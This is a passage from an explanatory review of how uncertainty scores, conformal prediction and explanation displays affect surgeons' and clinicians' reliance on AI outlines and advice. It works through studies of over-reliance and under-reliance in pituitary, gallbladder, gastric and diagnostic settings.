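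*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that outlines infected tissue on MRI scans of the spine. The method uses Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model many times with random parts switched off, and colours each pixel by its entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are evenly split. Researchers normally calculate this entropy from the average over all runs. A pixel that every run scores at 50% would then look the same as one that half the runs score near 0% and half near 100%. A physician can therefore see that the outline is doubtful, but not whether a clearer image or a better-trained model would help.

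Repeated runs also take time. Duan and colleagues' model took 4.2 seconds per patient to complete thirty runs, or more than half a second per image. A surgical video at 24 frames per second allows about 0.04 seconds per frame. Faster computers would narrow this gap, and the delay matters much less for a scan that a surgeon studies the day before surgery.

### Calibration

A certainty score is calibrated if it matches the share of correct answers over many cases. Of 100 tubes that a system labels with 90% certainty, about 90 should have the right label. If only 75 do, the system is overconfident.

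Expected calibration error is a common summary of how closely certainty scores match accuracy. The tester groups the outputs by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If two groups of 100 outputs have gaps of 15 and 5 percentage points, the error is (100 × 15 + 100 × 5)/200 = 10 percentage points, or 0.10.

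| Average score | Outputs | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 15 points |
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 5 points |

A calibrated score may still be useless. If a system labels 80% of tubes correctly and shows "80%" every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but the score doesn't help the surgeon tell a right label from a wrong one.

An uncertainty score can also be much higher than the actual error rate, as Duan and colleagues' results show. They divided 50 test patients into three groups by average uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages were 0.22, 0.49 and 0.79, and the model misclassified 2.1%, 8.7% and 18.4% of the pixels, respectively. The groups with higher uncertainty did have more errors, but a physician who took 0.79 to mean a 79% chance of error would overestimate the risk more than fourfold. Duan and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 0.092. They presumably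 used a different scale or set of pixels to calculate it, because the gap between average uncertainty and error rate is at least twice that large in every group.

Scores can also be calibrated overall but far too high for a dangerous minority of cases. Suppose a system gives 1,000 labels a score of 95% and 950 are correct, so the scores are perfectly calibrated overall. Forty of the labels come from severely inflamed gallbladders, and only 10 of those are correct. A surgeon operating on a severely inflamed gallbladder should therefore expect the label to be correct only 25% of the time.

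### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of possible labels. The developers choose how often the set must contain the true label. For a model that has to decide between "cystic duct" and "common bile duct", for example, they might choose at least 90% of the time. The method works whether or not the model's probabilities are calibrated.

1. They collect 99 images that the model hasn't trained on and whose true labels they know.
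2. For each image, they record the probability that the model gave to the true label.
3. They sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th, because (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. Suppose it is 30%.
4. For a new image, the system shows every label with a probability of at least 30%.

| Probability of cystic duct | Probability of common bile duct | Labels shown |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | Cystic duct |
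| 60% | 40% | Both |
| 20% | 80% | Common bile duct |

On the second image, an ordinary system would show "cystic duct: 60%". Showing both labels makes it clearer that the surgeon should identify the tube some other way, such as with an X-ray of the ducts, before cutting it.

The guarantee holds if the new image comes from the same kind of patients as the other 99. The probability for its true label is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is high enough for the system to show the true label.

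That 90% describes a long series of patients and doesn't give the chance that the set is right for the patient on the table. A set with both labels can't be wrong in this example, so all the errors occur when the system shows one label. Suppose it shows both labels in 400 of 1,000 operations and one label in 600, of which 100 are wrong. The sets contain the correct label in 900 operations, but a single label, the result that would encourage a surgeon to cut, is right only 83% of the time (500/600).

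As with calibration, results for inflamed gallbladders could be far worse than the average. If developers have enough images of inflamed gallbladders, they can repeat the procedure using only those images to get a separate guarantee for those patients. No version of the guarantee is certain to hold when the patients or the equipment change. It could also fail if surgeons switch on the display only when the anatomy confuses them, because those images would be harder than the ones the developers collected.

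Even 99% coverage would be low for this decision, because surgeons injure a bile duct in only about one in 1,000 operations. Guaranteeing 99.9% coverage would require at least 999 images with known labels. With fewer images, the method could only keep that guarantee by showing both labels every time.

### What neurosurgeons preferred

Surgeons seem to want information about certainty, at least in pituitary surgery. The pituitary is a gland at the base of the brain, in a bony hollow called the sella. Surgeons reach it through the nose and must open the bone between the two carotid arteries. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, published in October 2026, surveyed 47 neurosurgeons and trainees with at least a year's experience of this operation. Almost half worked in the United Kingdom and just under a quarter in the United States.

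The surgeons all saw the same still image with an AI outline, along with five displays in random order. The certainty score gave one percentage for each structure. The certainty map coloured each structure to show where the model's certainty was higher or lower. A similarity score compared the whole scene with the training images, and another display showed the two most similar training images. The fifth was a heat map. The surgeons rated each display from 1 to 5 on five statements, two of which appear in the table.

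| Display | Mean of all five ratings | "Shows me how accurate the AI prediction is" | "I understand how the AI works" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | 4.18 | 4.32 | 4.00 |
| Certainty score | 4.08 | 4.38 | 3.85 |
| Similarity score | 3.80 | 4.11 | 3.70 |
| Similar images | 3.68 | 3.64 | 3.83 |
| Heat map | 3.62 | 3.53 | 3.62 |

The surgeons also ranked the displays against a plain outline with no explanation. They ranked both certainty displays clearly above the outline, but not the heat map or the similar images.

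Surgeons who supported the certainty map said it showed them where to take more care or use another instrument to find a boundary. Others found it cluttered and doubted they would want it during an operation. Surgeons liked the score because it was quick to read, but several didn't know what to do with it. One asked, "is 75% certain good enough to allow you to drill next to carotid?" Another expected to accept a score of 80 if the other structures scored in the 60s, but reject it if they scored in the 90s. A third objected that the heat map showed which areas the model was using but not whether its output was certain.

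The survey measured preference rather than accuracy. The researchers drew the displays by hand with made-up but plausible values, so no surgeon could have used them to find an error. The invented certainty score still received the highest rating for showing how accurate the AI was. It also rated higher than the heat map for helping surgeons understand how the AI works, although a percentage contains no information about that. The researchers warn that people can be satisfied with an explanation they have misunderstood.

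### Tests in simulated operations

The same London group has also tested how AI outlines affect clinicians' performance. Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery*, asked 24 people, from medical students to experts, to mark the sella on six images, first alone and then with the AI's help. Hudson, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in pituitary surgery*, report that more than half of the surgeons changed their minds after seeing the outline. The overlap between the students' markings and the true sella improved by over 12 percentage points. Everyone used the AI on the second attempt, so some of the gain may have come from having a second look.

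A later experiment came closer to testing certainty displays. *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery* randomly divided 70 clinicians into two groups, and 64 finished. One group could call up an outline of the sella on six video clips. The other group also received labels showing how reliable each outline was, an explanation of the model and details of earlier publications about it. After marking each clip, the clinicians rated their trust from 1 to 7.

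When the AI performed best, median trust was 5.00 in both groups. When it performed worst, trust fell to 3.67 with the basic display and to 3.00 with the additional information. So clinicians noticed much of the decline without any labels, and the extra information made them somewhat more cautious. *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery* found no significant difference between the groups in how accurately they marked the sella on the best or worst clip. When the AI was inaccurate, markings varied less in the group with more information. How much the labels contributed is unclear, because that group also received the explanation and publications.

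The group then had 19 neurosurgeons remove simulated tumours from a physical model, with and without the AI system, at least two weeks apart (*Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery*). Their average score for surgical technique was 19.8 with the system and 17.3 without it, but they reported a higher workload when using it. The survey paper cites this work as a sign that certainty displays may improve performance. But the trial compared the whole system with no AI, so the gain could have come entirely from the outlines.

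### A score that ignores missed pixels

In October 2026 the group published its first results from live operations. *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that outlines the sella and the carotid arteries on video from the surgeon's camera. An earlier team had used AI in live pituitary surgery, but its system drew boxes around structures instead of tracing their edges.

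The outlines appeared on a second monitor, leaving the main view unchanged. They stayed off until someone pressed a foot pedal, and another pedal switched on the certainty score, for example "Sella: 92%". The system calculated the score by averaging the model's probabilities over all the pixels it had marked as that structure. It did this for every frame and smoothed the result to stop the number from flickering, so a sudden drop in certainty would have taken a moment to show fully. Khan and colleagues say they meant the score to indicate the model's confidence in the outline, not how accurate the outline was.

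Before the first operation, the model was trained on video from 97 patients and tested on 13 others. It outlined the sella well, with a precision of 84.7% and a recall of 88.0%. For the carotid arteries, precision was 54.3% and recall was only 13.6%.

Suppose the arteries cover 1,000 pixels in the test images. At that recall, the model marks 136 of them and misses 864. At that precision, those 136 are 54.3% of all the pixels it marks, so it marks about 250 in total, and about 114 of them are not artery. The certainty score is the average over those 250 pixels, so it could be 90% or higher regardless of the 864 artery pixels the model missed.

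The score can even rise as the outline gets worse. Suppose the model gives 200 of the 1,000 artery pixels a 95% probability of being carotid and the other 800 a probability of 55%. It marks them all, and the score is (200 × 95 + 800 × 55)/1,000 = 63%. Then the light changes and the 800 pixels fall to 45%, which makes "background" their more likely label, so the model marks only the other 200. Recall drops from 100% to 20%, while the score rises from 63% to 95%.

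A missed artery is the more dangerous error here because a surgeon may mistake the unmarked area for safe bone. A certainty map that extended beyond the outline could help by showing the 800 missed pixels as doubtful. But if the model gave those pixels only a 2% chance of being carotid, no display of its probabilities would reveal the artery. The surgeon would need an independent check, such as a Doppler probe, which detects flowing blood.

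Some clinicians already seem to give an AI system's negative results less weight than its positive ones. In *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, 54 of 56 users of a fracture detection system said it increased their confidence when it found a fracture. Only 32 said it made them more confident in ruling one out when it found nothing.

### Results from the live operations

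Khan and colleagues measured the 13.6% recall on an earlier model than the ones surgeons used in the operating room. After the test, they retrained the model on all 110 patients, including those in the test set, and kept adding patients from the trial as it went on. This probably improved the outlines, but the test patients could no longer provide an independent check, and the paper gives no precision or recall for the retrained versions. The evidence on those versions comes from observing the operations and reviewing the recordings.

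Eight patients took part. In the second and third operations, both on the same day, the system failed to start because of a fault in the computer's start-up settings. Khan and colleagues describe the outlines in the other six as follows.

| Operation | Patient | Sella outline | Carotid outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large tumour | Partly over a carotid artery | Not yet added |
| 4 | No tumour visible on MRI | Accurate | Only the centre of the artery's bulge |
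| 5 | Tumour spreading to the side | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |
| 6 | Two earlier operations | Partly correct | Partly correct |
| 7 | Returning tumour, distorted anatomy | Accurate at the centre | Artery not in view |
| 8 | Giant tumour | Accurate | Better than in operations 5 and 6 |

The error in the first operation was serious because the outline of the area to open extended over an artery that surgeons had to avoid. *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind*, a news report in The Next Web, says the system helped the team identify nerves and blood vessels during an operation in May 2026. Khan and colleagues say the first version outlined only the sella.

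The sixth patient is the most interesting case for certainty scores because earlier surgery can make a scene unfamiliar to a model, and an average of its probabilities may stay high in such a scene. The case-by-case results don't include the scores, so they don't show whether the score fell when the outlines were only partly correct. The comparison also used the surgical team's own view of the anatomy as the standard, so it would miss any mistake that the surgeon and the model shared.

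None of the six patients had a surgical complication, and reviewers did not see the surgeon significantly distracted. Ratings of surgical technique averaged 27.2 out of 30, compared with 27.0 in the two operations without the system and 28.6 in earlier operations. Six operations are far too few to establish safety. Even if the true complication rate were 39%, six operations in a row would have no complications about 5% of the time.

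One surgeon, who had helped develop the system, led all the operations. His team used the outlines just before opening the bone and the membrane behind it, when they also routinely use a Doppler probe and image guidance. Khan and colleagues introduced the system as a training aid and say that it must become more accurate and consistent before it supports decisions directly. They focused more on the AI's errors than on whether it improved a surgeon's decision. They say future studies should examine how surgeons rely on the certainty score.

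### Higher trust and faster review

Duan and colleagues studied how physicians responded to a working uncertainty display outside the operating room. Nine physicians each reviewed an AI's outlines of spinal tuberculosis on scans from 30 patients. For 15 patients they saw only the scan and the outline, and for the other 15 they also saw a map of the model's uncertainty.

With the map, average trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Trust rose most among the least experienced physicians, though there were only three physicians at each experience level. Ratings of the outlines' quality also rose, from 3.4 to 3.7, although the map didn't change the outlines.

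Whether this is good news depends on which outlines the physicians trusted more. The researchers deliberately included poor outlines, and five of the 30 were obvious failures. The map highlighted the wrong area in four of the five. But Duan and colleagues didn't measure whether the physicians noticed those errors or report separate trust ratings for the failures. The physicians may have worked faster because the map showed them the doubtful areas, or because it reassured them and they looked less carefully.

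A study of dentists gives some reason to worry about the second possibility. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, AI support made dentists more confident in their wrong assessments of tooth decay as well as their right ones. Confidence became a less reliable sign of being right among students and general dentists, while specialist radiologists' confidence still differed more clearly between right and wrong assessments.

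Duan and colleagues suggest sending outlines with an average uncertainty below 0.52 straight to automated measurement and surgical planning, and the rest to a senior specialist. In their test, 89.5% of the outlines below that limit were reliable, defined as a Dice score of at least 0.80. About one in ten outlines that skipped specialist review would therefore be unreliable, and with only 50 test patients, the true figure could plausibly be as high as 27%. The proportion may also be higher in ordinary practice, because the researchers excluded 34 patients whose scans were badly distorted by metal and 18 whose marked lesions were very small.

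## Whether clinicians catch wrong outputs

Duan and colleagues' plan works only if the senior specialist notices when an outline is wrong. Every check on an AI output before an irreversible step likewise depends on a clinician noticing errors. Researchers can test whether clinicians notice them by mixing wrong outputs with correct ones and counting how many of each the clinicians reject.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

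Over-reliance means following an AI output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, describes two forms of over-reliance. In commission, a clinician gives up a correct judgment because the system's advice contradicts it. In omission, a clinician misses a problem because the system raised no alert. A surgeon who cuts the common bile duct because the overlay labels it "cystic duct" may have made an error of commission, and one who drills into an artery that the overlay left uncoloured may have made an error of omission.

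Average accuracy can hide both over-reliance and under-reliance. Suppose a system labels 1,000 tubes as either cystic duct or common bile duct and gets 900 right. Three surgeons review all 1,000 labels.

| Surgeon | Wrong labels followed (of 100) | Correct labels rejected (of 900) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Questions some labels | 50 | 50 | 900 |
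| Questions many labels | 10 | 90 | 900 |

All three are right 90% of the time, but the last is much safer. A surgeon who follows a wrong label may cut the common bile duct, whereas doubting a correct one usually adds only the few minutes it takes to X-ray the ducts.

Many studies can't detect this difference. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, reviewed 82 studies in which people used AI explanations, and note that most papers in the field concentrate on understanding, trust and performance. A performance score reveals over-reliance only if the researchers report results separately for the cases the AI got wrong, and include enough of those cases. If a system is right 99% of the time, a test on 20 randomly chosen cases has an 82% chance of including no wrong outputs.

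Researchers also need to know how clinicians would have done on the same cases without the AI, because a case that misleads the model may mislead them too. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors in Spain hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and in some of these the doctors saw an AI's suggested diagnoses. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. Only the difference of 17 percentage points could be due to the AI, and it was not statistically significant. Overall, the AI raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the correct diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the three researchers is affiliated with the company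 that makes the system.

### Checking an alignment before drilling

Some navigation systems align X-rays taken during an operation with an earlier CT scan to show the surgeon where a drill or implant lies in three dimensions. A bad alignment makes every position on the display wrong. In *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, Cho, Do and colleagues (2025) built a model at Johns Hopkins University to catch bad alignments before the surgeon drills. It compares the real X-ray with an artificial one calculated from the CT scan, then recommends that the user accept or reject the alignment. They counted an alignment as good if known landmarks were on average less than 2 mm from their true positions.

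The model's advice came with two explanations. One was a Grad-CAM heat map of the X-ray. The other used conformal prediction, with a 90% guarantee, to show "accept", "reject" or both.

Cho and colleagues tested the model on images of the pelvis from five cadavers, and it was right 76% of the time. Of every 100 alignments, it correctly accepted about 23, correctly rejected 53, wrongly rejected 5 and wrongly accepted 19. So about 45% of the alignments it accepted were bad. These are the dangerous errors because the surgeon would go on to drill.

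Five people with engineering backgrounds then judged 12 alignments in each condition. Cho and colleagues chose engineers because people like them might one day oversee such systems. The test set contained equal numbers of the four kinds of output, so the AI was wrong half the time. The researchers weighted the results to match how often each kind occurs in the full collection.

| Who judged the alignment | Weighted accuracy |
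|---|---|
| People alone | 54.7% |
| People with the AI's advice | about 71% |
| People with the advice and explanations | 68.1% |
| The AI alone | 76% |

Participants trusted the AI more and found it more helpful when it came with explanations. They did well when the AI was right but often failed to overrule it when it was wrong. The explanations helped modestly with some kinds of error but did not raise the overall score.

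Over-reliance can't fully explain these scores, however. Anyone who followed the AI every time would have scored 76%, but people with the AI's advice scored about 71%, so they must have lost more by rejecting correct outputs than they gained by catching wrong ones. If they caught a quarter of the wrong outputs, for example, they must have rejected about one in seven of the correct ones.

The weighted score is also a poor measure of safety. About 72% of the alignments were bad, so a participant who rejected every one without looking would have scored 72%, higher than people did in any of the three conditions. That participant would have kept surgeons from drilling on any alignment, good or bad.

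The conformal display should have warned participants about some of the model's errors. The model was right on 76 of every 100 images. If the display's 90% guarantee held for these images, it included the right label for at least 90 of every 100, so it must have shown both labels, a visible sign of doubt, for at least 14 of the 24 wrong outputs. Cho and colleagues don't report whether participants did better on those cases.

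Five participants are too few to establish which display is better. If each judged three outputs of every kind, there were only 15 judgments per kind in each condition. Correct rejections count most in the weighted score, and changing one of those 15 answers would move it by 3.6 points, more than the gap between the two AI displays. Surgeons might also do better or worse than engineers. Cho and colleagues point out that the right threshold depends on the operation. In spinal surgery the acceptable error ranges from 0 to 3.8 mm, so a surgeon using an alignment that passed at 2 mm could injure a patient.

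### Larger studies of wrong advice

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. Clinicians at several centres diagnosed patients from written cases. Their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, and adding explanations did not prevent the drop.

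According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, these explanations openly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An explanation that reveals a model's shortcut should be the most useful kind, but only if the clinician recognises the shortcut and then distrusts the output. These clinicians apparently failed to do one or both.

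A more convincing explanation can make clinicians less likely to catch a wrong output. In 2024, Prinster and colleagues compared types of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. Physicians accepted the advice more quickly when the AI marked a specific area of the image, whether or not the advice was right.

Errors of omission can be just as serious. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in the British health service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The researchers tested only ten readers and deliberately included many AI errors, but the result still matters for surgery because an overlay can also miss a structure, as the carotid outlines did in Khan and colleagues'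 test.

Clinicians can miss errors in human advice too. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI or a supposed human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally. A surgeon who overrules an AI may therefore still follow a colleague who is just as wrong.

Clinicians can also use a poor system for a long time without realising how poor it is. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers did so on 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge a system's accuracy across a population.

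### The Oxford study

Individual clinicians respond differently, which the averages in these studies don't show. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a foetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Each clinician judged 65 images in three stages, at least a day apart. They worked first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed parts of earlier images that the model rated as similar, with heat maps marking the matching regions.

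The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate. It fell to 14.3 days when they also saw explanations, a further change small enough to be due to chance. All the clinicians went through these conditions in the same order, so practice could also have contributed.

Six clinicians did better with the explanations than with the estimate alone, by up to 7.1 days, and four did worse, by up to 4.6 days. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit. Clinicians who afterwards rated the explanations as helpful tended to be the ones who had improved.

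Nicolson and colleagues also proposed a way to measure over-reliance when an estimate can be slightly or badly wrong. They compare the model's error with the error in the clinician's first estimate. The clinician should move towards the model's estimate if it was closer to the truth, but doing so counts as over-reliance if it was further away. Suppose a foetus is 30 weeks old, the clinician first estimates 27 weeks and the model estimates 35. If the clinician then moves to 33, they have over-relied on the model.

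Oddly, this definition counts some improvements as over-reliance. If the same clinician moves only to 29, the new estimate is better than the original, but the move still counts as over-reliance because the model was less accurate than the original estimate. Nicolson and colleagues accept this because they want to judge whether following the model was justified, not whether the estimate improved.

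By this measure, clinicians relied on the model appropriately for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, again a difference that could be due to chance. In the last stage, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. It also reduced accuracy, because the model alone had an average error of only 9.4 days. One clinician agreed with the model on 97% of images before seeing explanations and 69% afterwards, and became less accurate. This clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

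The task was unusual because sonographers normally measure the head instead of judging age by eye. People who feel unsure may defer more to a model, but explanations still made some clinicians reject one that was usually more accurate than they were. A surgeon who reacted the same way to a correct warning about a duct could harm the patient by relying on the AI too little.

A diagnostic reasoning trial that Sánchez reviews also suggests that physicians under-rely on AI. Fifty physicians worked through complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or they may have asked GPT-4 poor questions, but the researchers tested neither explanation.

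### When overlays improved surgeons' decisions

The results are more encouraging when the AI shows surgeons where a structure lies. Ishibayashi, Inaki and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, studied operations to remove part of the stomach for cancer. The surgeon has to cut the membrane along the pancreas, and a badly placed cut can injure the pancreas. Twenty surgeons, most of whom had led only a few of these operations, watched a short video of each of four cases and drew where they would cut. They then watched the same video with an AI overlay and drew the line again.

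Three experts rated each line from 1 (clearly unsafe) to 5 (ideal) and counted scores of 1 or 2 as unsafe. The odds of an unsafe line were about a quarter as high with the overlay (odds ratio 0.25, plausible range 0.15 to 0.41). For example, if 40 of 100 lines were unsafe without the overlay (odds of 40 to 60), about 14 of 100 would be unsafe with it (odds of 10 to 60).

The overlay did this even though some of its outlines were poor. Its IoU was only 0.28 for the common hepatic artery, which supplies the liver. Accuracy may still matter, because the IoU was higher, at 0.66, for the pancreas, the main organ at risk from the cut. A low-scoring outline of a thin structure may also be enough to show the surgeon where to look.

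Part of the improvement may have come from a second look, since the overlay always came second. Ishibayashi and colleagues avoided this problem in their other experiment, where each surgeon watched three new cases with the overlay and three without, and half of the surgeons started with the overlay. The surgeons found the artery 9.5 seconds sooner with the overlay. But they all found the right artery every time, even without the overlay, so the experiment could not show whether it prevents mistakes.

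In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 150 surgeons to watch five clips of real bowel operations with or without an AI overlay. In two clips the operating surgeon injured a ureter, the tube that carries urine from the kidney to the bladder, and in a third the surgeon injured the pancreas. The other two clips contained no injury.

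| Clip | Correct without overlay | Correct with overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Ureter injury, routine operation | 22.7% | 40.0% |
| Ureter injury, difficult operation | 28.0% | 50.7% |
| Pancreas injury | 70.7% | 77.3% |
| No injury, near the ureter | 90.7% | 88.0% |
| No injury, near the pancreas | 80.0% | 88.0% |

Only the two ureter results were statistically significant. The overlay did not clearly increase false alarms, so the surgeons seem to have become better at recognising injuries, not just quicker to suspect them. Even with the overlay, only 20% of surgeons identified the ureter injury in the routine operation during the ten seconds in which it happened, compared with 5% of those without it. The study used only one clip of each kind, so another operation could give a different result. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the system.

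These results are good evidence that overlays can help surgeons notice what is on the screen. They are much weaker evidence about whether surgeons notice when the overlay is wrong, because neither team deliberately showed them a misleading one. The results also don't show that explaining an output makes it safer, because an overlay without a verdict is itself an output rather than an explanation of one.

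Surgeons notice some errors in overlays. Khan and colleagues report that in the first live pituitary operations, staff criticised the outlines of the carotid arteries and the overlay's distortion when an instrument was in view. Those errors were visible to people who already knew roughly where the arteries were. An error would be far harder to catch if the overlay matched the surgeon's own mistake, such as taking the common bile duct for the cystic duct.

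### Novices and experts

Experience reduces over-reliance but does not remove it. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first 10 correct so that the system seemed reliable and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
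|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally when the suggestions were right, so a test with only correct outputs would have missed the difference between them. Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The effect in a clinic is probably smaller, because systems in use err far less often than 12 times in 40 and no patient depended on the answers.

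In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8% across all participants and by 9.6% among students. Correct feedback raised it by about 13% in both groups. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved most with AI. In the paper's own results, emergency specialists also improved, by 42.6 points on subtle cases.

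The overlay in Ryu and colleagues' study mainly helped surgeons without an advanced certificate in keyhole surgery. Among these surgeons, recognition of the pancreas injury was 63% without the overlay and 81% with it. Among certified surgeons, it was 85% without the overlay and 70% with it, but this drop could easily be due to chance because each group had only about 26 certified surgeons. Ryu and colleagues speculate that an overlay might occasionally distract experts from their well-practised way of searching the image.

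A hospital therefore can't assume a check that works for senior surgeons will work for trainees. It also can't assume the reverse, because the Oxford clinicians' experience did not predict who would benefit from explanations.

### Recording one's own judgment first

A surgeon who identifies the duct before switching on the AI overlay can compare their own judgment with the AI's label, so any disagreement is obvious. If the surgeon sees the label first, it may influence what they see, and they may never form a separate opinion.

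The evidence that clinicians catch more wrong outputs when they answer before seeing the AI's output is only indirect. In the X-ray study, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's heat map and verdict, and wrong feedback still reduced their accuracy by 4.8%. That is much smaller than the falls in the mammogram experiment, but the tasks and systems were too different to attribute the smaller drop to the order of display. The Oxford clinicians also made their own estimates first, at least a day earlier, and some of them then agreed with the model on every image. Neither study included a group that saw the AI's answer first, which a fair test would need.

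Recording a judgment first also can't help when the surgeon and the model make the same mistake. It may even make the surgeon more confident, because the AI then appears to confirm an opinion the surgeon reached alone. But the approach takes little effort and suits gallbladder surgery well, because the surgeon already has a reason to pause before cutting and could name both structures aloud then.

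### Showing evidence against the output

Most explanations support the output they accompany. Greengrass argues that a useful explanation should also show which evidence weakens the output and what information is missing. His paper sets out a framework but does not test this proposal.

Displaying signs of doubt has not worked well so far. The engineers in the alignment experiment could see when the model considered both answers possible, and the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study could see that the model had relied on irrelevant features. A more direct warning did better in a randomised trial of 72 physicians trained to use AI. They worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and in three cases the advice contained serious planted errors. One group also saw a note on ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests and a colour-coded rating of its advice for each case, based on assessments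 by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The trial tested the note and the rating together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

A traffic light is easier to act on than a heat map because it shows the physician when to be suspicious and needs no interpretation. But it is also an AI output, and physicians could rely too much on a green light. Three other models may make the same mistakes as the first.

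Clinicians are probably also more likely to catch wrong outputs that are easy to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify independently. This could partly explain the contrast between the studies. A surgeon can follow a coloured tube to see where it ends, but nobody can reliably see a 2 mm alignment error by looking at two X-rays. Greengrass adds that clinicians may have little opportunity to question a written rationale before they act in time-critical procedures.

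### Training and warnings

General training in AI does not seem to be enough for physicians to catch wrong outputs. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group received error-free advice, and the other received advice with serious errors in three of the cases.

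The group with flawed advice reasoned less accurately, averaging 73.3% against the other group's 84.9%, according to a newsletter by Patel. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases would be about 23 percentage points, twice the average difference. Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't measure how much worse untrained physicians would have done. The course may have reduced the loss in accuracy without preventing it.

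Telling people how often a system fails may be more effective. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students classified invented tissue samples with help from an AI. One group was told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was correct 80% of the time, and a third was told nothing about its accuracy. Warning students about errors made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. They had no medical training, so the result may not apply to surgeons, but it suggests that the wording of a warning is worth testing too.

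Training could also focus on a particular system's failures. Surgeons could watch recordings in which the overlay labelled the wrong duct or missed an artery, and practise deciding when to stop. None of these studies tested such training. A convincing trial would test surgeons on failures they had not seen in training, because they could otherwise succeed by remembering the examples. It would also count how often they rejected correct overlays, since training only on failures could make them distrust correct overlays too.

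Surgeons' ability to catch errors may also weaken as they use AI. Sánchez reports a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In bowel examinations without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the fall. If the decline is real, clinicians who rely on AI every day could gradually become worse at noticing its mistakes. Regular practice without the overlay might prevent this, and it would also show whether a surgeon can still identify the ducts unaided.

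## How much a passed check should count

An AI output passes the check if a surgeon looks hard for errors and, as far as the surgeon can tell, the output and its explanation agree with the anatomy and the guideline. The surgeon can still be wrong to rely on it. How much a pass should increase the surgeon's trust depends mainly on how often wrong outputs would also pass.

### What the argument for checking assumes

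The argument for checking an explanation before an irreversible step has four premises:

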